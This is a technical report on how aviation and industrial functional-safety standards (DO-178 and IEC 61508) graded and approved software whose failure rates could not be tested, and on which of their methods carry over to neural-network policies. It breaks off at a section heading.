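# How functional safety standards accepted software they could not fully verify, and which of their methods suit learned AI systems

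## Why testing could not show that software was safe enough

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before it overheats is part of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but is not part of functional safety, because it does not have to act. This equipment used to consist mostly of switches, relays and valves. From the late 1970s computers took over more and more of the work in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories, and each industry had to decide how to approve the software. The best-known results are DO-178, a set of guidelines for aircraft software that first appeared in 1982, and IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial control and protection equipment. Both had to allow for the fact that the most critical uses required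 failure rates too low to measure before the system went into service.

In a short guide, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover (IEC, 2004). A worker lifts the cover to clean the blade. Once the cover has risen 5 millimetres, an interlock must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. This is a safety function, a defined action that keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. Its specification states what the function does and how likely it must be to work. The required likelihood depends on the harm (a bruise or an amputated hand) and on how often somebody lifts the cover.

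If an interlock consists of a switch, a relay and a brake, an engineer can list the ways each part can fail and work out what the machine will do in every case. This is usually no longer possible when the circuit includes a computer. The IEC concedes that such systems tend to be too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour.

### Random and systematic failure

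Engineers distinguish two ways the interlock could fail to protect the worker. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or damage, such as a corroded contact or a broken spring. Engineers can make a usable estimate of how often this happens from records of many similar switches, and a second switch in parallel helps protect against it. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or code, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, the interlock's program might go wrong whenever somebody lifts the cover, drops it and lifts it again within half a second. Every copy of the program would contain that mistake from the first day, so a second computer running the same program would go wrong too.

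Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), remarked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, since a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. They still calculated with failure probabilities because inputs arrive by chance. The program above fails every time on the double lift, but nobody knows when the next double lift will come. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore called the usual terminology misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, while the timing of failures in use remains as uncertain as it is for hardware.

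Each input that a program could receive produces either a right or a wrong output. The input distribution is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in a given use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defines the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a safety function fails when it is called on, as the chance that an input drawn from this distribution produces a wrong output. If that chance is p, and successive inputs are independent, the program handles n inputs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Because p depends on both the program and its use, the same code has a higher failure probability in a plant where double lifts are common.

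Some practising engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter at each run. It works 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter wraps round to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

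Both examples break the assumption that p stays constant. Ladkin and Littlewood state that assumption and restrict their mathematics to programs that in effect carry no memory from one use to the next, for instance because they return to a fixed starting state. The counter program does not meet this condition, and no leap day occurred while the leap-day program was under observation. The objection is a good reason to distrust many quoted failure rates. It also makes a very low rate even harder to establish by testing, because a probability that changes over time takes more testing to estimate, as Butler and Finelli pointed out.

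### The one-in-a-billion target

How low did the rate have to be? Aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean that nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, turns the phrase into a number. Suppose that 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, and that each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100. If none of the 100 is to occur in 10 million hours, each may have a probability of about

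1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

or one in a billion.

British regulators reached the same figure from accident records when they certified Concorde. According to the historical appendix in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, the regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults and divided this equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

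The round numbers in both derivations are conventions, and some are now out of date. Rushby notes that recent aircraft types have thousands of aircraft in service, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. A larger fleet makes the target seem less extravagant. In defence of the target, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system that just meets 10⁻⁹ has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The FAA has kept the figure as an aid to engineering judgement, but it adds that a calculation alone is not enough and that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

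### What a life test would take

The traditional way to establish a failure rate is a life test, in which testers run a number of copies under realistic conditions and wait for failures. If the failure rate is constant, the expected wait for the first failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies. Butler and Finelli applied this to a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. On average, one copy would take 1.14 million years to fail. The first failure would take about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times less strict, but a test with 10,000 copies would still take a little over 11 years. Fault-tolerant flight computers are also expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought that a test could rarely include more than ten.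 A test that stops at the first failure also gives a very poor estimate of the rate, so a usable estimate would take even longer.

Developers might instead try to predict the failure rate from the record of bugs already found. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extends the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed, 0.11 after the second and 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement is equivalent to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the extended line falls below that value after 23 bugs are removed.

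Finding the twenty-third bug would take an expected 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input, because the model predicts that the bug would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. Across the six programs, the time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the straight line continues for eleven more orders of magnitude, and there is no evidence that it does.

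The same diminishing returns appear at much more modest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and its repair improves the program less. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and the program's earlier record puts no limit on how bad a new one might be. For critical software, Littlewood therefore recommended the cautious course of treating a repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free operation since the last repair.

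### The rule for failure-free operation

A test run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure probability, at a chosen level of confidence. If a program fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. For 95% confidence, the tester picks n so that a program with failure probability p would pass only 5% of the time. This gives n ≈ 3/p, or 4.6/p for 99% confidence. The same rule holds for equipment that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate it for the range that industrial standards use, and the table below extends it to the aviation target.

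| Claim to be supported | Failure-free operation for 95% confidence | Failure-free operation for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| At most 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

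The number of years assumes that a single copy is being tested. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in service. This last assumption caused much trouble when companies tried to use old operating records as evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for some period without failing, can give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure, for example, would justify only even odds for the next thousand. To expect a billion hours without failure after such a test, the observer would have to start with a very strong belief that the program was good, and that belief would need grounds other than the test.

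### Why slow functions partly escape

The first two rows of the table differ from the last because a test of a few thousand demands is feasible, and many protection functions need no more. An emergency shutdown system in a reactor or a chemical plant, for example, does nothing for months and then has to work once. Its requirement is a probability of failure on demand, often one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and testers can simulate demands one after another without waiting for real emergencies. If the system also resets after each demand, every trial starts afresh, which fits the mathematics well.

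Butler and Finelli calculated how much a lower input rate reduces testing time, keeping their strict mission requirement and assuming that each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. At one input an hour the figure is 32 years, and at one a month it is 16 days. They did not think many designers would benefit. A flight control system must process ten or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually spend longer on each input. Somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

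Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The test equipment then becomes the weak point. After a million simulated demands without a recorded failure, the chance of a fault in the simulator, or in the program that checks the answers, may be higher than the failure rate being tested. Running several separately written programs side by side does not reduce the testing needed either, because showing that they do not fail together takes just as much.

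### Learned policies

These calculations do not depend on a program's internal workings, so they apply equally to a learned policy, which is a mapping from inputs to actions set by training rather than written by programmers, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle from camera images. The other available evidence is different, however. If written code cannot be tested enough, an assessor can at least read it. DO-178 requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and Rushby explains that, for the most critical software, tests derived from the requirements must exercise the branches in the code. A learned policy has no line-by-line design to which requirements could be traced. Its developers choose the form of the network, the training data and the measure of success, and training then adjusts a large number of numerical weights until the outputs score well.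 No particular weight implements a particular requirement. A gap in the data can produce a systematic failure even if every line of the training program is correct, and retraining may alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, a retrained policy is a new program, so its count of failure-free hours returns to zero.

### The regulators' choice

Regulators had three options for written software. They could bar it from the most critical functions, lower the target to a level that testing could support, or keep the target and accept another kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought lowering the target was reasonable for some systems, at least early in their service, because it would replace an unprovable technical claim with an open political decision about acceptable risk. Butler and Finelli considered only the second and third options,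 found neither appealing, and called the position "a terrible bind".

Civil aviation took the third course. When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls, the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it was "not able to establish to a fully verifiable level" that the software was sound. *Design for Validation* cites his remark as a sign that certification was premature. In the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explained that its methods for assessing failure probabilities did not in general apply directly to software, because it was not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors left after development and testing. It referred manufacturers to DO-178A, the version of the guidelines then in force. Littlewood and Strigini later summed up this policy, in what they admitted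 some people called a caricature, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". The FAA still follows the policy. Where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, manufacturers may rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking the design. The process has to be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences.

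## How DO-178 graded aircraft software by the harm a failure could do

The aviation industry set out its version of development assurance in DO-178. RTCA, a non-profit organisation in Washington, publishes the guidelines after committees of manufacturers, regulators and others agree on the text. The FAA accepts other ways of showing that software is fit to fly, but most developers use DO-178.

### Four versions in thirty years

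*Introduction to DO-178C*, published by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes the 1982 version of DO-178 as a prescriptive set of processes focused on documents and testing. Developers interpreted it in different ways, and it did not distinguish between critical and non-critical systems. DO-178A, in 1985, introduced levels of criticality so that developers could spend less effort on less critical software. It remained prescriptive and was vague in places. For example, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that DO-178A required tests based on the structure of the code but did not define what kind of structural test was acceptable.

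DO-178B, which RTCA published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It replaced most of the prescribed methods with objectives, which are results that developers must achieve by methods they choose. It also sorted software into five design assurance levels (DALs), A to E, with tables of the objectives that apply at each. The level determines how much evidence a piece of software needs.

Work on DO-178C began in 2005. RTCA published the standard in December 2011, although some authors date it to January 2012, and regulators recognised it in 2013. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), the committee wanted to modernise the guidelines "without raising the bar". It corrected errors and added to the tables some objectives that had been hidden in the text. It also wrote a separate document on software tools and supplements on three newer techniques: model-based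 development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a design or program has a stated property.

### From a failure to a level

For example, safety engineers assessing the software that moves fuel between an airliner's tanks ask what would happen if it stopped, moved fuel wrongly, or moved fuel when it should have done nothing. The last two are often worse than stopping, because fuel in the wrong tank can unbalance the aircraft or starve an engine. The engineers then classify the severity of the worst outcome, which determines the software's level.

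AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* lists fuel management as a typical Level B function, but the software would belong at Level A on an aircraft where one error could starve every engine of fuel at once. The other examples in the table below also come from AdaCore, except rudder control, which comes from Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*. The number of objectives is Rushby's count for DO-178B.

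| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | Rudder control | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Every condition must affect its decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Fuel management | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Every decision must go both ways |
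| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | Radio contact with air traffic control | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | no figure given | 28 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | Passenger entertainment | no figure given | 0 | No requirement |

### The evidence for one function

Developers of the fuel software start from system requirements, such as keeping every engine supplied and the aircraft in balance. They turn these into high-level software requirements, which might give the tank levels at which each pump starts. They then write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, followed by the code and tests based on the requirements.

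Developers record at each step which item came from which. Andersen and Romanski explain in Communications of the ACM that this traceability is meant to produce software that does what the requirements specify and nothing else. If a low-level requirement has no parent, somebody may have added a function that nobody intended, so the requirement needs a safety assessment. A requirement that no code implements indicates missing work.

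Reviewers check every item against written criteria. For some objectives, the reviewer must be someone other than the developer, which DO-178 calls independence. Electronic Design reports that 24 of the 66 objectives for the most critical software require it. Reviews find many problems. Andersen and Romanski report that in 13 projects totaling about 250,000 lines of code, engineers found 77% of all recorded problems by reading and thinking about the material, and most of the rest by running tests or measuring coverage. The projects belonged to a company that sells this kind of verification, and some of the problems were errors in comments and documents, but the proportion is still high.

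The FAA has too few engineers to follow every project, so it delegates most of the oversight to designated engineering representatives (DERs). The FAA approves them, but they usually work for the manufacturers or for independent firms. A DER typically holds four review meetings: one on the plans, one when about half of the requirements, design and code exist, one when about half of the verification is complete, and one on the finished evidence. Rushby acknowledges that this arrangement can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that an insider knows the system better than a visiting inspector would, and that the FAA could not otherwise afford so many reviewers.

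### Modified condition/decision coverage

Suppose the fuel software may open a transfer valve only if the inner tank is low, the outer tank contains fuel, and there is no leak warning. In code, this is one decision with three conditions joined by "and". Suppose the programmer mistakenly typed "or" between the second and third.

At Level B, the tests must make the decision come out both true and false. Two tests are enough, and the faulty program passes both. In the first, all three conditions are true and the valve opens. In the second, the inner tank is full and the valve stays shut.

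Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For three conditions joined by "and", four tests do this:

| Test | Inner tank low | Outer tank contains fuel | No leak warning | Valve should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | true | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | no |
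| 4 | true | true | false | no |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition. The faulty program opens the valve in tests 3 and 4, which reveals the mistake.

A decision with n conditions usually needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. The saving is small for three conditions, but 36 conditions have 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A systems. Two of those expressions had 36 or more conditions. Four fifths had only one, and for those MC/DC requires no more than Level B does.

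Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code, not whether the code is correct. If the programmer had left out the leak check, tests could cover all the remaining code without a leak warning ever occurring. DO-178B therefore requires developers to write tests from the requirements first, then measure how much of the code those tests reach. Extra tests written from the code to fill the gaps would raise coverage without checking whether the code meets the requirements.

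Rushby finds three purposes in the MC/DC objective. The obvious one is thorough testing. The second is to force developers to write very detailed requirements, because tests derived from vague requirements will not reach all the branches. The third is to expose code that no requirement-based test can reach, which might otherwise run in circumstances nobody foresaw. DO-178B does not state these purposes, so Rushby warns that a developer who substitutes another technique may achieve thorough testing but lose the other two benefits without noticing.

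### How correctness could lower a failure rate

The tolerable failure rate at Level A is a hundred times lower than at Level B, but Level A adds only one objective and requires independent checks on more of them. None of the objectives involves measuring a failure rate; they all concern whether the software is correct. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour?

Bertolino and Strigini, and separately Littlewood, suggested an answer around the turn of the century, and Rushby applied it to DO-178B. They call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger property than correctness, because correct software can still follow a bad requirement. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can hold a degree of belief that it is, and more evidence of correctness can reasonably raise that belief. For a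 system that acts on demand, the chance of failure on a random demand is

P(fails) = P(perfect) × P(fails if perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. With cautious estimates for the rest,

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software contains faults, which in effect sets P(imperfect) to 1. They typically ask for enough random testing to show that it fails in fewer than one demand in a thousand. If they accepted that good development practice gives at least a nine-in-ten chance that the software is free of faults, testing would only have to show that it fails in fewer than one demand in a hundred. By the rule for failure-free tests, they would then need about 300 successful demands instead of 3,000 for the same overall result.

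Aviation, by contrast, takes no credit for testing as a measure of reliability and in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail. The estimated probability of failure then depends only on P(imperfect), so a target of 10⁻⁹ would require near-certainty that the software is perfect.

Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Software had contributed to several incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. But aircraft software is also tested extensively as part of the whole aircraft. If this testing keeps P(fails if imperfect) below 10⁻³, the development process need only account for a P(imperfect) of about 10⁻⁴, or about one imperfect Level A program in ten thousand.

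These figures are rough because the simple formula applies to demands, while the aviation figures are rates per hour, and Rushby admits to cutting corners in converting between them. Nobody can check the result by counting imperfect programs, because a program whose fault has never caused a failure looks the same as a perfect one. The formula shows that a regulator could trade confidence in the development process against testing, but not how much confidence each objective deserves.

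### NASA's reconstruction of the argument

The committee behind DO-178C had planned to write down the reason for each objective early in its work, partly to settle its own debates. Pothon reports that the text came too late to help. In *Explicate ’78* (2018), the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon then tried to reconstruct the whole argument from the published documents. Their strict rules were to keep to the wording of the guidelines, speculate as little as possible, and finish the reconstruction before judging it.

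The argument starts with Level D, where the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support this conclusion. The first is that the high-level software requirements faithfully develop the system requirements, and the second is that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Because both claims are about correctness, the argument also has to assume that a separate process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements. Developers must also report any requirement they add, so that the safety engineers can examine it. If all this holds, software that is correct is also safe. If the system requirements are bad, a team can follow DO-178C perfectly and still produce dangerous software that implements them correctly.

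Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a group of objectives was sufficient, so they could write little more than that meeting the objectives is sufficient for the level. Committee members had agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least about why an objective belonged to one level and not another. The grading therefore rests on the experience and judgement of the people who wrote it, and nobody has derived it from the failure rates in the table.

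### The safety record

The best evidence for DO-178 is that airliners rarely crash because of their software. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Dewi Daniels (2014), who worked in aircraft software verification, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators had not blamed software failure for the loss of any of these jets in passenger service. He called this "a comforting and surprising result". Ten years later, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) knew of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to check the implementation against its specification.

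Most of the serious incidents involving aircraft software came from faults in the requirements. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine for lack of fuel, although there was fuel in other tanks, and diverted to Amsterdam. The healthier of its two fuel-management computers was supposed to take charge, but both had developed faults, and the selection logic chose the one that could no longer send its commands. Rushby calls the flaws in some of these incidents egregious, and attributes this one to improper requirements rather than a programming error. When a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the software had also done what its requirements specified, in a situation that the people who wrote them had not foreseen.

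The worst case is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. The code worked as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby classify this as a failure of requirements, because the design did not account for how likely and how dangerous a fault in one sensor was. The claim that software has caused no crashes therefore holds only if requirements errors are not counted as software failures. The scarcity of coding errors can be credited to DO-178, but the standard was never designed to catch mistaken requirements.

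It is much harder to establish whether the higher levels produce better code. Daniels knew of no public data on the defect rate at Level A, the differences between levels, or the value of any single objective. He proposed an experiment in which one team would verify a piece of open-source software to Level D while another took it through Levels C, B and A, so researchers could count the defects found at each step.

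The closest comparison came from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Andy German reported in 2003 that static analysis, which examines code without running it, had found "no significant difference" in anomaly rates between its Level A and Level B software. Daniels quoted this finding in 2014, but he had led one of the analysis teams and did not think it supported any conclusion about DO-178B. Daniels (2019) explained in a mailing-list message, *Thorough Test Suite?*, that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the teams examined it. The anomalies they counted ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines and came from a supplier with no experience of safety-critical work; the DER rejected it. Published accounts conflict on whether the analysis came before or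 after certification. The comparison is too weak to show whether Level A adds anything, and there is no better one.

Rushby lists several other features of the industry that could also explain the good record. Investigators study every accident and publish what they find. A few experienced companies do most of the work, and new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to update the guidelines. Aircraft manufacturers have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Pilots matter too. When a Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly near Perth in 2005 after a fault in a unit that supplied flight data, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

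If the objectives are the main reason aircraft software has been good, an inexperienced company that follows them should produce equally good software, but if the main reason is culture, the same company could complete all the paperwork and still do badly. Rushby was worried in 2011 because manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety work, whose DERs were outside consultants. Daniels concluded that cutting any part of DO-178B to save money is dangerous as long as nobody knows which parts matter.

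### A neural network in the same job

Suppose a developer replaces the fuel rules with a small neural network trained on simulated flights. This learned policy has a narrow, fixed function, and much of DO-178 still applies to it. The hazard analysis and system requirements stay the same, because the consequences of a wrong fuel transfer don't depend on what kind of program made the decision. Configuration control, which records the exact version of everything that went into the product, extends easily to training data and weights. Independent reviewers can examine the data, the test plan and the results. The code that loads the weights and does the arithmetic can go through the DO-178 process like any other program.

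At Level D, DO-178C's written requirements would put the network at little disadvantage. The standard no longer requires low-level requirements or source code at this level, a change that Pothon says was meant to help developers who buy software from vendors that do not release them. The tests only have to check the finished program against its high-level requirements. A developer could do that for a network if the requirements are precise enough to test.

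From Level C upwards, developers must also trace low-level requirements to the code. No particular weight in a neural network implements a particular requirement, so the developer can link a rule against moving fuel during a leak warning to tests but not to any part of the design. Reviewers also lose their main way of finding problems, because they can learn almost nothing from a table of weights about whether the network will obey the rule.

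DO-178 covers code that no human wrote, namely the instructions a compiler produces. Developers do not usually have to trust the compiler, since they can test its output and, at Level A, must examine any instructions that do not correspond directly to the source code. A training program also turns an input into something that runs, but the training data do not specify the correct output for every situation, so developers have no complete specification to compare the weights with.

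Structural coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks. A common type of network computes many weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. The program does this by looping through the same few lines of code for every artificial neuron. A single input will usually run all of those lines and, because some sums are negative and others positive, take the only real decision in both directions. One test could therefore satisfy even the Level A criterion for the core of the program, but it would serve none of the purposes that Rushby identified. The testing would not be thorough, the requirements could be as vague as before, and unwanted behaviour could be encoded in weights used in every calculation.

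As a substitute for code coverage, Pei and colleagues suggested in 2017 that testers measure "neuron coverage", the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC in 2018, treating neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Both measures are harder to satisfy than code coverage, but a neuron does not correspond to a requirement, so activating it is not evidence that anybody has tested a required behaviour. Neuron coverage is also a poor basis for a certification objective because, when Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase it in 2020, the tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs.

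Formal verification is more promising for small networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks for an experimental system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Their program instead searched mathematically for any input within a stated range that would break a given rule. If it showed that no such input existed, the rule held for the whole range. It proved some rules, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few.

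Such a proof is stronger evidence than any coverage figure, but it has to meet DO-178C's conditions for formal methods. The analysis may raise false alarms but must never miss an error, and one that ignores rounding can break this rule. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that some networks with proofs based on exact arithmetic could still fail when a computer rounded the numbers.

A proof also requires a rule that the network must satisfy. Engineers could write such rules for the collision-avoidance networks because the inputs were five numbers with a plain physical meaning, such as distance and speed. Nobody has a comparable formula for every camera image that contains a runway. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but for images they have mostly proved that small changes to a given picture will not alter the answer, which does not show that the answer was right. This limitation, which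 faster tools do not remove, is one reason the industry has been writing separate guidance for machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. They consider the specification and its verification the difficult steps for learned systems in general, because engineers seldom understand how a learned behaviour will work in every circumstance. For foundation models, the large general models on which many AI products depend, the earlier steps are also difficult, because developers do not know where customers will use the models and so cannot analyse the hazards or write the system requirements. Even the parts of DO-178 that suit the fuel network may therefore not suit a general-purpose agent.

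Under the formula for possible perfection, aviation's approach depends on a very small P(imperfect). If the fuel network gives a wrong answer in even one test in ten thousand, it is known to be imperfect, so P(imperfect) is 1 and no amount of documentation can lower it. Unless developers can prove the network against a complete set of requirements, they must rely on testing alone, as the nuclear regulators do. Testing cannot in practice demonstrate the rates that the table sets for Levels A and B, so meeting them would require something outside the network, such as a separate monitor simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect.

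## How IEC 61508 gave industrial software a safety integrity level

DO-178 covers only aircraft, and the people who wrote it knew roughly what a failure could do. IEC 61508 is a general industrial standard that has to serve chemical plants, power presses and packaging lines, where a failure could cause anything from a bruise to an explosion. It therefore gives engineers a method for working out how dependable each safety function must be, rather than setting a failure rate for any particular machine. It sorts these requirements into four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs). Software takes the level of the function it serves, but its developers do not have to show that it achieves the matching failure rate.

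### From British guidance to an international standard

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and two volumes of guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. In 1985 the IEC set up a task group to find out whether a single standard could cover programmable electronics in every industry. This led to a working group on whole systems, which collaborated with an existing group on software. The two groups later widened the scope to all electrical and electronic safety equipment.

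Drafts of IEC 61508 circulated in the mid-1990s as IEC 1508. A late draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), already contains most of the material described below, and later editions have kept its title. The IEC published the first edition in seven parts between 1998 and 2000. The IEC catalogue dates the second edition to 30 April 2010. Committees for particular industries have since based their own standards on IEC 61508, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

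A third edition is nearly ready. Voting on the IEC's general requirements (2026) and software requirements (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and both are still listed as in development. The web page *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. It is published by the 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the British committee work. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

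### From a hazard to a SIL

The pressure in a chemical reactor vessel can rise out of control. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the feed if the pressure exceeds that limit. If this safety function fails when it is needed, the vessel bursts.

Engineers start by estimating how often the pressure would rise dangerously if the function did not exist. Suppose they use plant records and knowledge of the equipment to estimate once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The standard defines tolerable risk by what society accepts in the circumstances, but leaves companies and regulators to decide how often such an accident would be tolerable. Suppose they settle on 5 accidents in 100,000 years, or 0.00005 a year.

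An accident happens when the pressure rises and the function fails, so

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

To keep the accident rate down to 0.00005 a year, the probability of failure on demand must be at most 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005. The function may fail once in 2,000 demands. This puts it in SIL 3:

| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Function needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
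|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The right-hand column is for equipment such as the blade interlock, which a worker relies on many times a day. If it breaks, an accident is likely to follow soon, so the accident rate is close to the interlock's failure rate. The two scales agree where they meet, at one demand a year. A function that is needed once a year and fails on one demand in 1,000 allows one accident in 1,000 years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 10⁻⁷ an hour. The upper limit of SIL 3 is one failure in 1,000 demands on the first scale and 10⁻⁷ failures an hour on the second.

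Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities, so the grade alone does not guarantee a tolerable accident rate. A shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.0009 would also be in SIL 3 but would allow almost twice as many accidents as the company had agreed to tolerate, so the engineers still need the original figure of 0.0005.

They can also divide the risk reduction among several measures. If the vessel has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, the electronics have to prevent an accident only on those occasions, about once in a hundred years. Their permitted failure probability therefore rises to 0.005, which falls within SIL 2, a level that is cheaper to build. The calculation multiplies the two failure probabilities, so it is valid only if nothing is likely to disable both at once.

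No company may claim that a single safety system, even one with several parallel channels, does better than the bottom of the scale, which is a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ on demand or a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. According to the IEC's 2025 draft of the software part, these figures represent what is currently achievable for relatively complex systems. A company whose plant needs more protection must add a separate system or make the hazard less likely.

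### Where the calculation stops

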